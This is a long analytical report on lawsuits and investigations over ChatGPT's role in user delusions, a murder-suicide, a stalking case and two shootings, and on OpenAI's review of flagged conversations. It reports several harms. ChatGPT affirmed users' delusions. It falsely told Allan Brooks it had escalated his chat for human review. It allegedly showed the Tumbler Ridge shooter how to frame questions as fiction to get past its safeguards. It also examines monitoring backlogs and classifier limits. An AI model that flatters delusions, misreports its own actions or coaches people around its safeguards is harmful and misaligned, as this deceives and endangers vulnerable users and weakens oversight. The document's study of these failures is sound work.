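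The last two figures cover only that conversation, titled "Chronoarithmic Time Travel", though Landymore, in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*, presents them as covering everything ChatGPT wrote to Brooks. The rate varied between conversations, according to Adler, and this one may well be among the worst.

The figures also don't include rates for ordinary chats, so nobody can say whether these scores would have singled Brooks out. ChatGPT probably over-validates plenty of people who want help with a wedding speech, and a classifier that measures praise doesn't distinguish praise for a speech from praise for a delusion. The figures do support a narrower criticism by Adler, reported in Nolan (2025), *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, that OpenAI had a tool that could detect this behaviour but had not connected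 its signal to the rest of its safety systems.

Adler's other main finding, which can be judged without a baseline, concerns ChatGPT's claims about reporting itself to OpenAI. Brooks told it to do so once he realised that the discovery was false, and it said it would immediately escalate the conversation for review. When Brooks asked if that was true, it said that his expressions of distress had automatically set off a moderation flag and that it had also triggered one manually. A few hours later he asked about progress, and ChatGPT told him that it had submitted several critical flags and that the conversation was now marked for human review as a high-severity incident.

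ChatGPT could not start a human review or check whether an automatic flag existed. Its statements to the contrary were so insistent that Adler, who knew how these systems worked, asked OpenAI whether it had added the ability to start a review. OpenAI confirmed that it had not. Zane Shamblin's chats contain a similar false claim, that a human was taking over the conversation. Adler also mentions a user who died in April 2025 and had believed that ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives. Such false claims are dangerous because a person who thinks help is already on its way has less reason to look for it elsewhere. In Brooks's case, the claim probably did less damage than the earlier replies, because by then he no longer believed in the discovery and soon emailed OpenAI himself.

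In his emails to OpenAI, Brooks described severe psychological harm and offered his transcripts. The support team replied by explaining how to change the name ChatGPT used for him. He asked for his report to go to the company's safety or legal staff and got a generic message about chatbots making mistakes. Eventually, his lawyers say, a support agent wrote that his experience went beyond typical errors and "highlights a critical failure in the safeguards". That statement will help Brooks in court, although the agent was answering an upset customer and had probably not investigated what went wrong.

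Brooks's lawyers make too much of another admission. Under a heading that says ChatGPT and OpenAI acknowledged the manipulation, they quote ChatGPT telling Brooks that it had reinforced a false narrative and should have stopped. But by then Brooks was angry and accusing it, and a model that tends to agree with its user will also agree with an accusation. The lawyers also argue that ChatGPT's list of his symptoms, such as skipped meals, indicates that OpenAI was aware of his condition. The list shows that the information was in the chat, but not that anyone at the company had read it.

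OpenAI told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, including by encouraging breaks in long sessions. After Brooks sued, a spokesperson called the situation heartbreaking and said the company was reviewing the filings, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Ontario recruiter sues OpenAI, alleging unsafe product design*. OpenAI did not dispute ChatGPT's messages to Brooks in either statement.

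Michael Lines, who sued in July 2026, describes a similar pattern. According to Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), he told GPT-4o that he believed he was Jesus Christ. When he worried that he was "just in a crazy delusion", it answered that doubt was part of the journey. He attempted suicide and woke up in hospital. Within days he was using ChatGPT again, and he alleges that it tried to draw him back, as Ars Technica's *Man told ChatGPT he was feeling delusional. ChatGPT insisted he was Jesus* (2026) reported. His lawyers write that he was already spiralling into a manic episode and that GPT-4o drove him deeper. This claim is more modest than Brooks's claim that ChatGPT produced delusions in a healthy man, and it may be easier to prove.

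### The killing of Suzanne Adams

In early August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Greenwich, Connecticut. Police reports going back to 2018, years before he began using ChatGPT, describe alcoholism, suicide threats and suicide attempts.

Much of what the public knows about Soelberg's chats comes from videos of them that he posted online. The Wall Street Journal reported that ChatGPT assured him he was sane and rated his risk of delusion as near zero. He told it that new packaging on a vodka bottle meant someone was trying to poison him, and it agreed that this fitted a covert attempt on his life. When he said his mother had tried to drug him through his car's vents, it said it believed him. It also said a receipt for Chinese food contained symbols for his mother and a demon,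 and suggested ways to test whether she was spying on him.

These replies are worse in one respect than the ones Brooks received, because they concern a real person who lived with Soelberg. Brooks's false belief about numbers mainly endangered himself. Once ChatGPT had agreed that Adams was a poisoner, Soelberg could see an attack on her as self-defence.

On 11 December 2025, a bank acting as executor of Adams's estate sued OpenAI and its business partner Microsoft in a California state court, as Fortune (2025) reported. Later that month Emily Lyons, the administrator of Soelberg's estate, sued OpenAI in federal court. According to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, the estates bring the same kinds of claim, including design defect and failure to warn. But each estate seeks compensation for a different death, and their interests conflict.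 The bank can portray Soelberg as a dangerous man whom OpenAI made more dangerous, while Lyons has to present him as a victim.

The two estates also have to prove different things. Adams's estate has to show that ChatGPT encouraged delusions in a way that led a user to harm someone else, and that OpenAI knew or should have known of that risk. Soelberg's estate has to show the same about harm to the user, so a jury could accept one claim and reject the other. OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause the second suit as a duplicate, but the judge let it proceed, partly because of this difference.

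Lyons alleges that ChatGPT encouraged Soelberg to end his mother's life. None of the replies described above goes that far. In them, ChatGPT agrees that she was a threat but doesn't tell him to hurt her. The posted chats are a biased sample because Soelberg chose them. He wanted people to believe him, so he had little reason to publish replies that urged him to see a doctor, but he may also have held back the worst exchanges. OpenAI's records could show whether he left out either kind.

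### The stalking case and the order to block an account

In April 2026 a San Francisco woman suing as Jane Doe alleged that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to stalk her. *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (Edelson PC, 2026) describes him as a 53-year-old entrepreneur who came to believe he had invented a cure for sleep apnea. Her lawyers say GPT-4o called his work a remarkable breakthrough, told him that powerful forces were watching him, and treated helicopters near his home as evidence. When Doe urged him in July 2025 to stop relying on ChatGPT and see a mental health professional, he replied that ChatGPT had scored him "a level 10 in sanity".

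After she ended the relationship, he had ChatGPT write dozens of reports about her in the style of clinical psychology. One scored his integrity at 96% and hers at 26%. He sent such reports to her family, friends and colleagues. Her lawyers argue that ChatGPT let him produce long, official-looking documents faster than he could have alone, and that these were harder for her to counter than ordinary hostile letters.

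Doe has never seen the chat logs. According to a footnote in the complaint, her lawyers relied on the documents he sent her, his descriptions of his chats, emails with OpenAI on which he had copied her, and changes in his behaviour. The reports show what ChatGPT wrote but not what he had asked for, and he could have dictated the scores. Her lawyers attribute the reports to GPT-4o, and the logs would show whether he used that model.

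The emails are better evidence because they include OpenAI's own words. On 28 August 2025 the company told the man that it was deactivating his account for activity related to "Mass Casualty Weapons". He appealed, and later that day OpenAI said that it had carefully reviewed the account, was upholding the ban and would not consider further appeals. The next day it wrote that the deactivation had been a mistake, apologised and restored his access.

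He then complained that he hadn't got his paid subscription back, and linked to a ChatGPT report that gave Doe's full name. OpenAI's Trust and Safety team advised him to check that he was using the right account. He answered that this was a matter of life or death and he was writing 215 scientific papers so fast that he had no time to read them. The company restored his subscription. As with Brooks, the staff who answered his email dealt with an account problem and missed or ignored his mental state.

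Doe's lawyers say that a human reviewer restored the account although it contained conversations titled "Violence list expansion" and "Fetal suffocation calculation". Their evidence is a screenshot he sent her around 25 September, four weeks after the reinstatement. Elsewhere in the complaint, they cite the same titles as signs that he became more dangerous after OpenAI restored his account. The screenshot therefore doesn't establish what a reviewer could have seen in August.

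One of the titles may also be less sinister than it sounds. The law professor Eugene Volokh, in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026), guesses that it refers to the man's theory that sleep apnea in pregnant women suffocates fetuses. The man's list of files supports this, since it includes a paper on that subject. OpenAI's classifier might have mislabeled similar material as talk of mass killing. That would explain the flag and the quick reversal, but not why OpenAI left the account open after Doe's report.

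She sent that report to two OpenAI addresses on 13 November 2025. It named the man, described him as her former boyfriend and stalker, and said he had spent seven months using ChatGPT to humiliate her. She wrote that ChatGPT's authoritative-looking documents were validating his delusions and making him more unpredictable, and she asked for a permanent ban. OpenAI replied the next day that her report was "extremely serious and troubling" and that it was reviewing the information, but she says she heard nothing more.

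The man's messages became threatening that winter. On 31 December he left a voicemail warning that she might not walk away with her legs intact. Her lawyers say he also used ChatGPT to encode a death threat as a string of characters and sent it to her family, though any free encoding tool could have done the same. The lawyers quote no reply in which ChatGPT encouraged a threat. Police arrested him in January 2026, and prosecutors charged him with four felonies involving bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him unfit to stand trial and committed him to a mental health facility, but the state took too long to transfer him there from jail. On 8 April the court dismissed the charges and ordered his release.

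Doe sued the next day. In Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe’s Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026), she asked for an emergency order requiring OpenAI to keep him off ChatGPT, tell her if he tried to return, warn the police and other potential victims, and give her the chat logs. On 13 April Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account suspended until a hearing on 6 May and to give the logs to her lawyers by 17 April, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

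OpenAI says it had already suspended the account on 8 April, when it first learned of the situation. Doe's lawyers say it agreed to do so on 9 April. When OpenAI first learned of the situation matters more than the one-day difference, because Doe had written to the company five months earlier and has its reply. In a statement quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI said it was reviewing her filing and had improved ChatGPT's ability to recognise distress and calm conversations. It did not explain the August reversal or the silence after her November report.

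In granting the order, the judge did not rule that OpenAI had done anything wrong. At this stage a judge weighs how likely the plaintiff is to win and compares the harm each side would suffer in the meantime. Keeping one account closed for three weeks did almost no harm to OpenAI, but it may have harmed the user, who wasn't a party to the case. OpenAI argued that barring a person from using ChatGPT for any purpose would restrict his speech too broadly, and cited a Supreme Court decision against barring people from internet platforms. Volokh agreed that the order raised serious free-speech concerns, but noted that OpenAI could have closed the account voluntarily without raising them.

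The instruction to hand over the logs will probably matter more to the lawsuit than the suspension. Doe's lawyers obtained that instruction within days of filing, and they can use the logs to test their claims about what ChatGPT told him and what a reviewer could have known.

### The Florida State University shooting

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. The accused, Phoenix Ikner, was a 20-year-old student. A year later he was still awaiting trial on charges of murder and attempted murder.

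Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI after reviewing chats from an account linked to Ikner. According to Ars Technica's *Florida probes ChatGPT role in mass shooting* (2026), Uthmeier said ChatGPT had given the gunman "significant advice" and would face murder charges if it were a person. OECD's *ChatGPT Used to Plan and Execute Florida State University Shooting*, a machine-written database entry, describes ChatGPT providing information about weapons, tactics and media attention. OpenAI says ChatGPT is not responsible for the attack.

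Uthmeier's two-word phrase could describe a wide range of replies. A chatbot might give a hunter asking about a firearm the same answer it would give a killer, and a student might ask about press coverage of shootings for an essay. The case against OpenAI is much stronger if the questions came together, or followed messages that revealed a plan, than if they were scattered among months of homework. The phrase doesn't show which happened, and Uthmeier was speaking to the press about a company he was investigating.

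### How well the records support each alleged role

The evidence that ChatGPT confirmed false beliefs is strong. Brooks's transcript is complete, several people with no stake in his lawsuit have read it, and OpenAI hasn't disputed its contents. Soelberg posted only some of his chats, but they show the same behaviour, as do the passages Lines quotes. It is harder to show that ChatGPT's confirmation caused the harm. Soelberg had a long history of crises, and Lines's lawyers describe a manic episode already under way.

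Brooks asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times and believed its answers, then began to break free of the delusion when another chatbot, Gemini, told him the opposite. He was already uneasy because nobody had answered his warnings, so Gemini may only have completed a change that had already begun. Still, an honest answer to one of his earlier checks could plausibly have spared him some of those three weeks.

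The same can't be assumed of everyone. In a July 2025 email to Doe, her former boyfriend wrote that ChatGPT used to tell him he was "metabolically broken" and accepted his findings only after thousands of hours of input from him. If that is right, he got a contrary answer and kept going until it changed, so a single correction would not have been enough. ChatGPT would have had to maintain its position for months, or OpenAI would have had to keep his account closed.

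Doe's case is also the main evidence that ChatGPT helped a user keep up an obsession with another person. Doe received the reports ChatGPT produced, so a jury can read them. There is less evidence that ChatGPT deepened the man's fixation rather than giving him material for one he already had. Her best evidence concerns OpenAI itself. She wrote to the company while the harassment was continuing, about a man whose account it had already banned once, whereas Brooks wrote only after his delusion had ended. She can argue that OpenAI should have acted on what it knew in November 2025, even if ChatGPT never made the man worse.

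In the Florida case, the public evidence that ChatGPT gave the gunman useful information is thin, consisting largely of officials' descriptions. The causal question also differs from that in the delusion cases. A search engine would not have told Soelberg, week after week, that his mother was plotting against him, but it could have answered many factual questions about weapons. The plaintiffs therefore need to show that ChatGPT gave the gunman something he could not easily have found elsewhere, such as advice fitted to his own plan, or that his messages gave OpenAI a reason to intervene. The families of the Tumbler Ridge victims rely heavily on the second argument.

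## What former employees say about the review of flagged conversations

A plaintiff who argues that OpenAI should have stepped in has to show that the company could have done so in time. That depends on how soon someone at OpenAI reads a conversation after a classifier flags it. The company's public descriptions of the process don't include waiting times, so most of what outsiders know about the delays comes from former employees.

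### The teenager who set a date

The Observer and Tortoise centered their investigation on a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, whom they call Sarah. She described a teenager who told ChatGPT that he wanted to shoot his classmates. He had a map of the school, a list of names and a planned date. A classifier flagged the conversation, but the date had passed by the time a person reviewed it.

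Sarah found no evidence that he went ahead. A school shooting would almost certainly have made the news, so he probably didn't carry one out. He may have invented the story, changed his mind or been caught by a parent. He may also have hurt himself without anyone reporting it. On the day he had named, OpenAI couldn't have known which of these was true, because nobody there had read what he wrote.

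No lawsuit is known to concern him. As far as Sarah could tell, nobody was hurt, so nobody has an obvious claim, and he can't be matched to a complaint without his name. The public has no chat record, court filing or police report to check, only an anonymous insider's account reported by journalists. Such accounts are still useful because complaints nearly always concern conversations that ended badly, and a dangerous-looking conversation that came to nothing would normally stay inside the company.

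His case also differs from the Tumbler Ridge shooting, where OpenAI staff had read the user's conversations eight months before the attack and the dispute is about what they decided. In his case, the delay meant that nobody could make a decision until it was too late to help.

### What happens to a flagged conversation

In OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, the company describes how it handles possible violence. With the queue added, the process runs as follows:

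1. Automatic systems scan what users write and do. Besides classifiers, they include reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and hash-matching, which compares uploaded files with digital fingerprints of known material.
2. A flagged conversation waits for a reviewer.
3. A trained reviewer reads the flagged messages, the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, give it a low priority, find a violation or pass the case on.
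4. If OpenAI finds an offence that merits a ban, it aims to cut off access immediately. It may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop new ones. The user can appeal.
5. A limited number of cases that suggest serious real-world harm go to a deeper investigation, in which staff assess the risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult ones.
6. If OpenAI concludes that there is an imminent and credible risk to other people, it notifies the police.

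OpenAI doesn't mention the second step. It promises to act immediately only once it has determined that a user broke the rules, so it could keep that promise and still ban someone months after the message that warranted the ban. The test for calling the police has a similar weakness. A threat may be imminent when the user types it, but if a reviewer reads it after the threatened date, reporting it can no longer prevent anything.

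OpenAI says its criteria for referral are flexible because a user may not mention the target, means and timing of an attack. The teenager had named people, a place and a date, so a reviewer would have needed little of that flexibility to refer his conversation. If a reviewer had read it in time, deciding whether to call the police would probably not have been difficult.

Some safeguards work without a reviewer. OpenAI says in *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) that it uses a real-time router, software that sends the sensitive parts of a conversation to a model better suited to them. The router can improve the next reply within seconds, but it doesn't alert anyone outside the chat. Alerts to parents about possible self-harm depend on trained reviewers as well as automatic detection, so a long review queue could delay them too, unless OpenAI handles them separately.

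### The reported backlog and the size of the team

According to the investigation, flagged conversations could wait months for review, and the review team had between 12 and 60 members and did not work around the clock. ChatGPT has a reported 1.2 billion weekly users.

A range of 12 to 60 is too wide to be a confirmed headcount. The reports of a backlog and gaps in cover come from insiders, and OpenAI's April description includes nothing that would confirm or refute them. However, in an August 2025 statement quoted by Noor Al-Sibai of the technology site Futurism, OpenAI acknowledged that a "small team" reviews the conversations of users who are planning to harm others.

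The range may be so wide partly because people counted different things. OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team also looks for covert political campaigns. In June, OpenAI (2026) posted a recording of an event about foreign influence on American debates over AI, where one speaker was a team member who works on misuse of AI by groups in China. If 60 is the size of the whole team, fewer than 60 people were reading threats of violence.

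Even at the larger figure, there is only one reviewer for every 20 million weekly users. The delay depends more on the number of flags per reviewer, since reviewers read only flagged conversations. Neither OpenAI nor the newspaper has given that number.

The lack of round-the-clock cover matters even without a backlog. A team that worked 40 hours a week in one time zone would be off duty for 128 of the week's 168 hours. If a student wrote on Friday evening that he would attack his school on Monday morning, nobody would see it until he was already there. Keeping one person on duty at all times takes just over four full-time employees, so even a team of 12 could have two people on every shift if it had no other work. A company of OpenAI's size could have arranged night cover, at least for the most urgent flags.

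OpenAI defended the team in September 2026, in response to new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told NPR that the investigators and the legal department report to him and "work hard to define standards and processes" for police referrals, as OPB reported. He denied that the people making these decisions fail to prioritise safety. He said they come to work knowing they may have to make a decision they will think about for the rest of their lives.

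Kwon's statement and Sarah's account can both be true, because conscientious reviewers with far too much to read will still reach some conversations late. Kwon defended the staff's motives and standards, but in the quoted statement he didn't say how many staff there are or how long a flagged conversation waits for review.

Tim Marple, who worked on the investigations team in 2024, criticises the arrangement under his own name. He told NPR that only people who profit from the technology examine AI companies' safety systems. He has also argued that the police should judge whether a threat is credible, according to SFist's *ChatGPT has now been used in two high profile violent attacks* (2026). Marple now helps run Maiden Labs, a nonprofit that works to identify AI risks, so he has a professional interest in the subject. His published remarks are about who should make the decision and don't corroborate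 the backlog.

### Why most flags would be false alarms

Even if the police made the decision, someone would still have to find the dangerous conversations first. That is hard even with an excellent classifier, because very few users are planning an attack. The numbers in the following example are assumed, except for the reported 1.2 billion users and the upper estimate of 60 reviewers.

Suppose that in one week 120 of the 1.2 billion users are planning an attack, or one in ten million. A classifier catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 0.01% of everybody else:

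- Attackers flagged: 120 × 0.99 ≈ 119
- Other users flagged: 1,200,000,000 × 0.0001 ≈ 120,000
- Share of flags that are right: 119 ÷ 120,119 ≈ 0.1%, or about one in 1,000

The classifier correctly clears 99.99% of harmless users, but 999 of every 1,000 people it flags are harmless. Harmless users outnumber attackers by so much that even a tiny error rate produces far more false alarms than real ones, which statisticians call the base rate problem.

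Sixty reviewers who each read 50 cases a day get through 15,000 in five days, about an eighth of the total. If they take cases in no particular order, they reach about 15 of the 119 attackers. Twelve reviewers working at the same rate get through 3,000 cases and reach about three attackers. A reviewer who reads 50 cases in an eight-hour day has less than ten minutes for each, which might be enough for a map and a list of names but not for a record like Allan Brooks's 3,000 pages.

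If the same number of flags arrives every week and the sixty reviewers start with the oldest, the wait for a review grows by seven weeks each week. By the end of the second week, about 240,000 flags have come in, which is 16 weeks' work, and someone flagged that day waits another 14 weeks for a reviewer.

OpenAI can't have worked exactly like this for long, because the queue would soon have stretched to years. If its backlog held steady at some months, it was either getting far fewer flags than in the example or closing many of them unread. The reported backlog could therefore have been stable, with reviewers roughly keeping up with new flags but never catching up with the old ones, or it could have been growing steadily. A temporary team could clear a stable backlog, but a growing one needs a permanent change.

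### Ranking, hiring and stricter flags

OpenAI could reach more of the dangerous conversations by reading the worst first, hiring more reviewers or flagging fewer people. The table compares these options over one five-day week. It assumes a good ranking would put 90% of the flagged attackers among the first 15,000 cases. It also assumes a stricter classifier would wrongly flag only 0.001% of harmless users but catch 80% of attackers instead of 99%.

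| Arrangement | People flagged | Cases read | Attackers reached, of 120 | Attackers never flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 reviewers, no ranking | 120,119 | 3,000 | 3 | 1 |
| 60 reviewers, no ranking | 120,119 | 15,000 | 15 | 1 |
| 60 reviewers, ranked by severity | 120,119 | 15,000 | 107 | 1 |
| About 480 reviewers | 120,119 | 120,119 | 119 | 1 |
| 60 reviewers, stricter classifier | 12,096 | 12,096 | 96 | 24 |

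Ranking does best for the staff time it takes, since the same sixty people read the same number of conversations and reach seven times as many attackers. But it depends on dangerous people sounding dangerous. Someone who asks a few calm, practical questions may rank below thousands of angry teenagers, and if new conversations keep ranking above theirs, nobody will ever read what they wrote.

The teenager in Sarah's account would not have had that problem, because any sensible ranking should have put a map, a list of names and a date near the top. The late review therefore suggests that OpenAI wasn't ranking well, or that even its most urgent cases had to wait. But if the date he set was only a few hours away, the lack of night cover could explain the delay without any fault in the ranking. Knowing how long before that date the conversation was flagged would help to distinguish these explanations.

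The stricter classifier misses 24 attackers, compared with one before. Reviewers still reach far more attackers with it than with the looser classifier without ranking, because a flag helps only if someone reads it, and sixty reviewers can finish the stricter classifier's 12,096 cases in just over four days. A company with few reviewers may therefore prevent more attacks by flagging fewer people, although it would then have no warning on file about some of those who went on to kill.

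If OpenAI hired enough people to read every flagged conversation, they would see those of nearly all the attackers, but they would also read the conversations of 120,000 harmless people a week, or more than six million a year if they were different people each week. If reviewers wrongly judged 1% of those harmless users to be credible threats, OpenAI would report 1,200 innocent people to the police every week, about ten for every real attacker. With the stricter classifier, the same error rate would lead to 120 wrongful reports a week.

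These mistakes could do serious harm. Armed officers who arrive expecting a killer may frighten or injure someone who was writing a novel or having a breakdown. Al-Sibai reported that OpenAI's announcement that it might call the police had already angered many people. Marple's proposal would let the police judge credibility. Police can check whether someone owns a gun or has made threats before, which OpenAI usually can't, but they would need the names and messages of many harmless people.

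OpenAI could also lock flagged accounts automatically until someone had read the conversation. This would stop ChatGPT from helping a possible attacker further during the wait, without requiring anyone to read more chats. In the example, however, it would lock out 120,000 harmless people a week, most of them for months. Locking accounts would be more reasonable for a few hundred of the highest-ranked cases, provided that a reviewer looked at each one within hours.

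### The privacy cost of more human reading

Sarah used to feel as if she read people's diaries for a living, according to the Pulitzer Center. People confide in ChatGPT partly because they think nobody is listening, and some would say less if they expected a reviewer to read it. A person who hides suicidal thoughts from a chatbot for that reason might tell a friend instead, or tell nobody.

OpenAI says it limits what reviewers can see and holds them to confidentiality rules. But *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reported, from leaked internal documents and real prompts, that people also read users' chats to improve OpenAI's models, a purpose unrelated to emergencies. The chats can include sensitive personal information. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) puts the number of contractors in the hundreds.

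If both reports are right, OpenAI has had several times as many people reading chats to improve its product as looking for users in danger. This weakens any argument that privacy prevents it from hiring more reviewers. But the contractors couldn't necessarily switch to assessing threats, which requires knowing who the user is and being trained to judge danger. They can rate the quality of an answer without knowing the user's identity or reading the message the same day.

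Having people read more conversations may also create legal duties. Constantin notes that Europe's top court ruled in 2025 that the company that collects users' data is responsible for informing them. OpenAI would have to tell European users who reads their messages, and that warning could discourage some of them from talking about a crisis. Improving how flags are ranked avoids much of this difficulty because it changes which conversations people read without increasing the number.

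### What one former employee can establish

Sarah is a good witness to what a reviewer saw because she worked inside the process. She could know what the teenager had written, that a classifier had flagged it, and that the date had passed by the time a person opened it. She was much less able to know whether he had a weapon or would have used it. Her account also cannot establish that his case was typical, because people tend to remember the conversations that frightened them most.

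Readers also can't judge her motives or memory because they don't know who she is. A former employee may have left on bad terms, or may exaggerate to get a neglected problem fixed. But people who speak about a former employer often risk their careers, so an honest witness could reasonably want anonymity as much as a dishonest one. Her account describes the team when she worked there, and OpenAI could have hired more reviewers since.

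Evidence from the lawsuits only loosely supports parts of her account. Edelson PC's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* repeats the Raine family's claim that OpenAI's system flagged Adam many times and no meaningful intervention followed. This could be because of a backlog, or because OpenAI's investigators weren't yet searching for self-harm. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) recounts how ChatGPT falsely promised Brooks an internal review, but this doesn't show how long real reviews took.

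The stalking case suggests that not every review was slow. OpenAI answered the appeal by Jane Doe's former boyfriend within a day and lifted his ban the next day. If people made those decisions, the company could get someone to look at an account within hours when a paying customer complained. Doe says OpenAI only acknowledged her report. Different staff may have handled appeals, but it would damage OpenAI if users who wanted their accounts back got a faster review than people who were afraid of those users.

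OpenAI's internal records could settle most of these questions. The times at which the teenager sent the message, the classifier flagged it and a reviewer first opened it would establish the delay. The conversation's classifier score and place in the queue would show whether the system had correctly rated how serious it was. The reviewer's notes could show what Sarah or her colleagues did next, including whether they banned him or told the police even though the date had passed.

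To find out whether he was an exception, a court or regulator would need the waiting times for all flagged conversations, separated by severity, the staff rota, and the number of flags closed unread. An average for the whole queue could mislead. If reviewers read nine in ten serious threats within an hour but overlooked the rest for months, the typical wait would be short, and OpenAI would need to find out why they overlooked the others. If most serious threats waited for weeks, the problem would be the size or organisation of the team.

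Internal messages would also matter. Managers who had never seen the waiting times could say they didn't know about the problem, though a plaintiff would ask why they hadn't checked. If reviewers had warned them in writing that threats were going unread until after the planned date, the managers would find it much harder to defend a decision to leave the team as it was. Sarah could testify about such warnings if a plaintiff found her, and OpenAI's lawyers could question her, but the messages would be stronger evidence because reviewers wrote them before anyone had a reason to slant them for a lawsuit.

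## The Tumbler Ridge shooting and the decision not to call the police

The families of the Tumbler Ridge victims say OpenAI should have reported the shooter to the police in June 2025. Their case depends on who decided not to and whether that decision was reasonable given what the company knew.

### From the flag to the attack

Over several days in June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in a remote town in British Columbia, described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI's vice president of global policy, Ann O'Leary (2026), told the Canadian government in a letter that the company's automated system had detected the account and that the case had gone to human review.

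About a dozen employees discussed the messages, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Some saw them as a warning of real violence and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, but the managers decided against it. A spokeswoman told the Journal that a referral required a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others", and that Van Rootselaar's activity had not met that standard. OpenAI banned the account. Mother Jones reported in April 2026 that the company had since confirmed this sequence of events.

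OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who come back, but O'Leary wrote that the company discovered Van Rootselaar's second account only after her name became public.

On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, by then 18, took two guns from her home, where she killed her mother and 11-year-old stepbrother. The New York Times (2026) reported that she killed five students and an educational assistant at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School and shot two other students. She died there, apparently by suicide. The attack was Canada's deadliest school shooting in almost four decades, according to Grenada Chronicle's *The chatbot murder guide* (2026).

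Canadian police put the toll at eight dead and about 25 injured, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). Reports of nine deaths include Van Rootselaar herself. The Logic counts six children killed: her stepbrother and five students. *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice* (Dupré, 2026) puts the injured at 27. If only two survivors had gunshot wounds, most of the injured must have been hurt in some other way.

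A police spokesman confirmed in *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026) that OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the attack. But the company had already met British Columbia government officials on 11 February without mentioning what it knew, and asked them for an RCMP contact the next day. This account comes from the premier's office, via The Globe and Mail and *OpenAI failed to disclose Canadian trans shooter's ChatGPT history*, an article on the partisan news site The Post Millennial. The OpenAI representatives at the meeting may not yet have known that the company had banned the suspect's account the previous summer, because someone at the company first had to connect the account with the suspect.

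The request suggests that OpenAI had no regular contact at Canada's national police force. That would have slowed a referral in June 2025 but not prevented one. OpenAI later reported a Brazilian user through the FBI, and it could presumably have reported a Canadian the same way.

### The chats that Mother Jones published

On 24 September 2026 Mother Jones published what it said were Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT. The magazine reported that OpenAI had closed her first account because she sought advice about mass killings at a famous, real shopping mall. On her second account, ChatGPT allegedly told her how to get round its safeguards by presenting her questions as fictional or hypothetical, and then gave her tactical information. In November the Canadian news site The Tyee published Follman's account of the story, *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (2026). That month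 Mother Jones published another investigation, about ChatGPT's alleged help with weapons, which *GVPanorama* (Armed with Reason, 2026) summarised.

Mother Jones did not disclose how it got the chats. OpenAI had not answered requests for comment when The Canadian Press published *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) two days later. The magazine's reporter told Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, that he was still seeking answers too. The RCMP said every company it had asked for information had complied, but did not say whether the published quotations were accurate. The quotations are therefore weaker evidence than Allan Brooks's transcript, which several outsiders have read in full.

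If the quotations are genuine, those from the second account count against ChatGPT's training and OpenAI's efforts to detect banned users who return, but not against the people who made the decision in June 2025, because those conversations came later. According to Dupré, Van Rootselaar discussed mass violence with ChatGPT for months. O'Leary did not explain why nobody noticed this on the second account when the automated system had flagged the first. The hypothetical wording may have kept the classifier's scores low, or the system may have flagged her again and nobody read the conversation in time. OpenAI's logs would show which.

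The detail about the mall is more relevant to the June decision. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI "did not identify credible and imminent planning" on the first account. A real target would be one element of a plan, but a teenager in a remote northern town who names a famous mall may be fantasising about somewhere she has only seen online. The Decoder mentions that she allegedly simulated a mass shooting in a mall on Roblox, which is consistent with either a fantasy or a rehearsal. OpenAI's reviewers presumably didn't know about the Roblox game.

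### The private complaints and OpenAI's denial

The plaintiffs in the seven private suits filed in April 2026 include the mother of a girl who died and a 12-year-old student whom Van Rootselaar shot. Students, teachers and a principal who were at the school filed thirty more in September, according to Claims Journal. These 37 suits do not include British Columbia's own, filed later in September over OpenAI's alleged duty to warn the police. No court has applied such a duty to an AI company, as Sharma (2026) points out in *B.C. sues OpenAI*.

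David Eby, the province's premier, blamed OpenAI for the September suits, saying it had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). Eby was not neutral, since his government planned to join the litigation and he was campaigning in an election by the end of the month.

The September plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's system flagged the first account for "gun violence activity and attack planning". They say an internal safety team recommended giving the chat logs to the police and the company's leaders vetoed the idea. The quoted label may only be the name of a category that the classifier uses. If so, it would be evidence of the sort of content the system had detected, but not that any reviewer had found a plan.

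The plaintiffs allege that the global affairs team and its head, Chris Lehane, a veteran political strategist, were responsible for the decision not to call the police. They claim that OpenAI put its reputation before other people's safety. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that it was "absolutely false to say Chris Lehane was involved with our original referral decision". He also denied that the investigators report to Lehane in any way.

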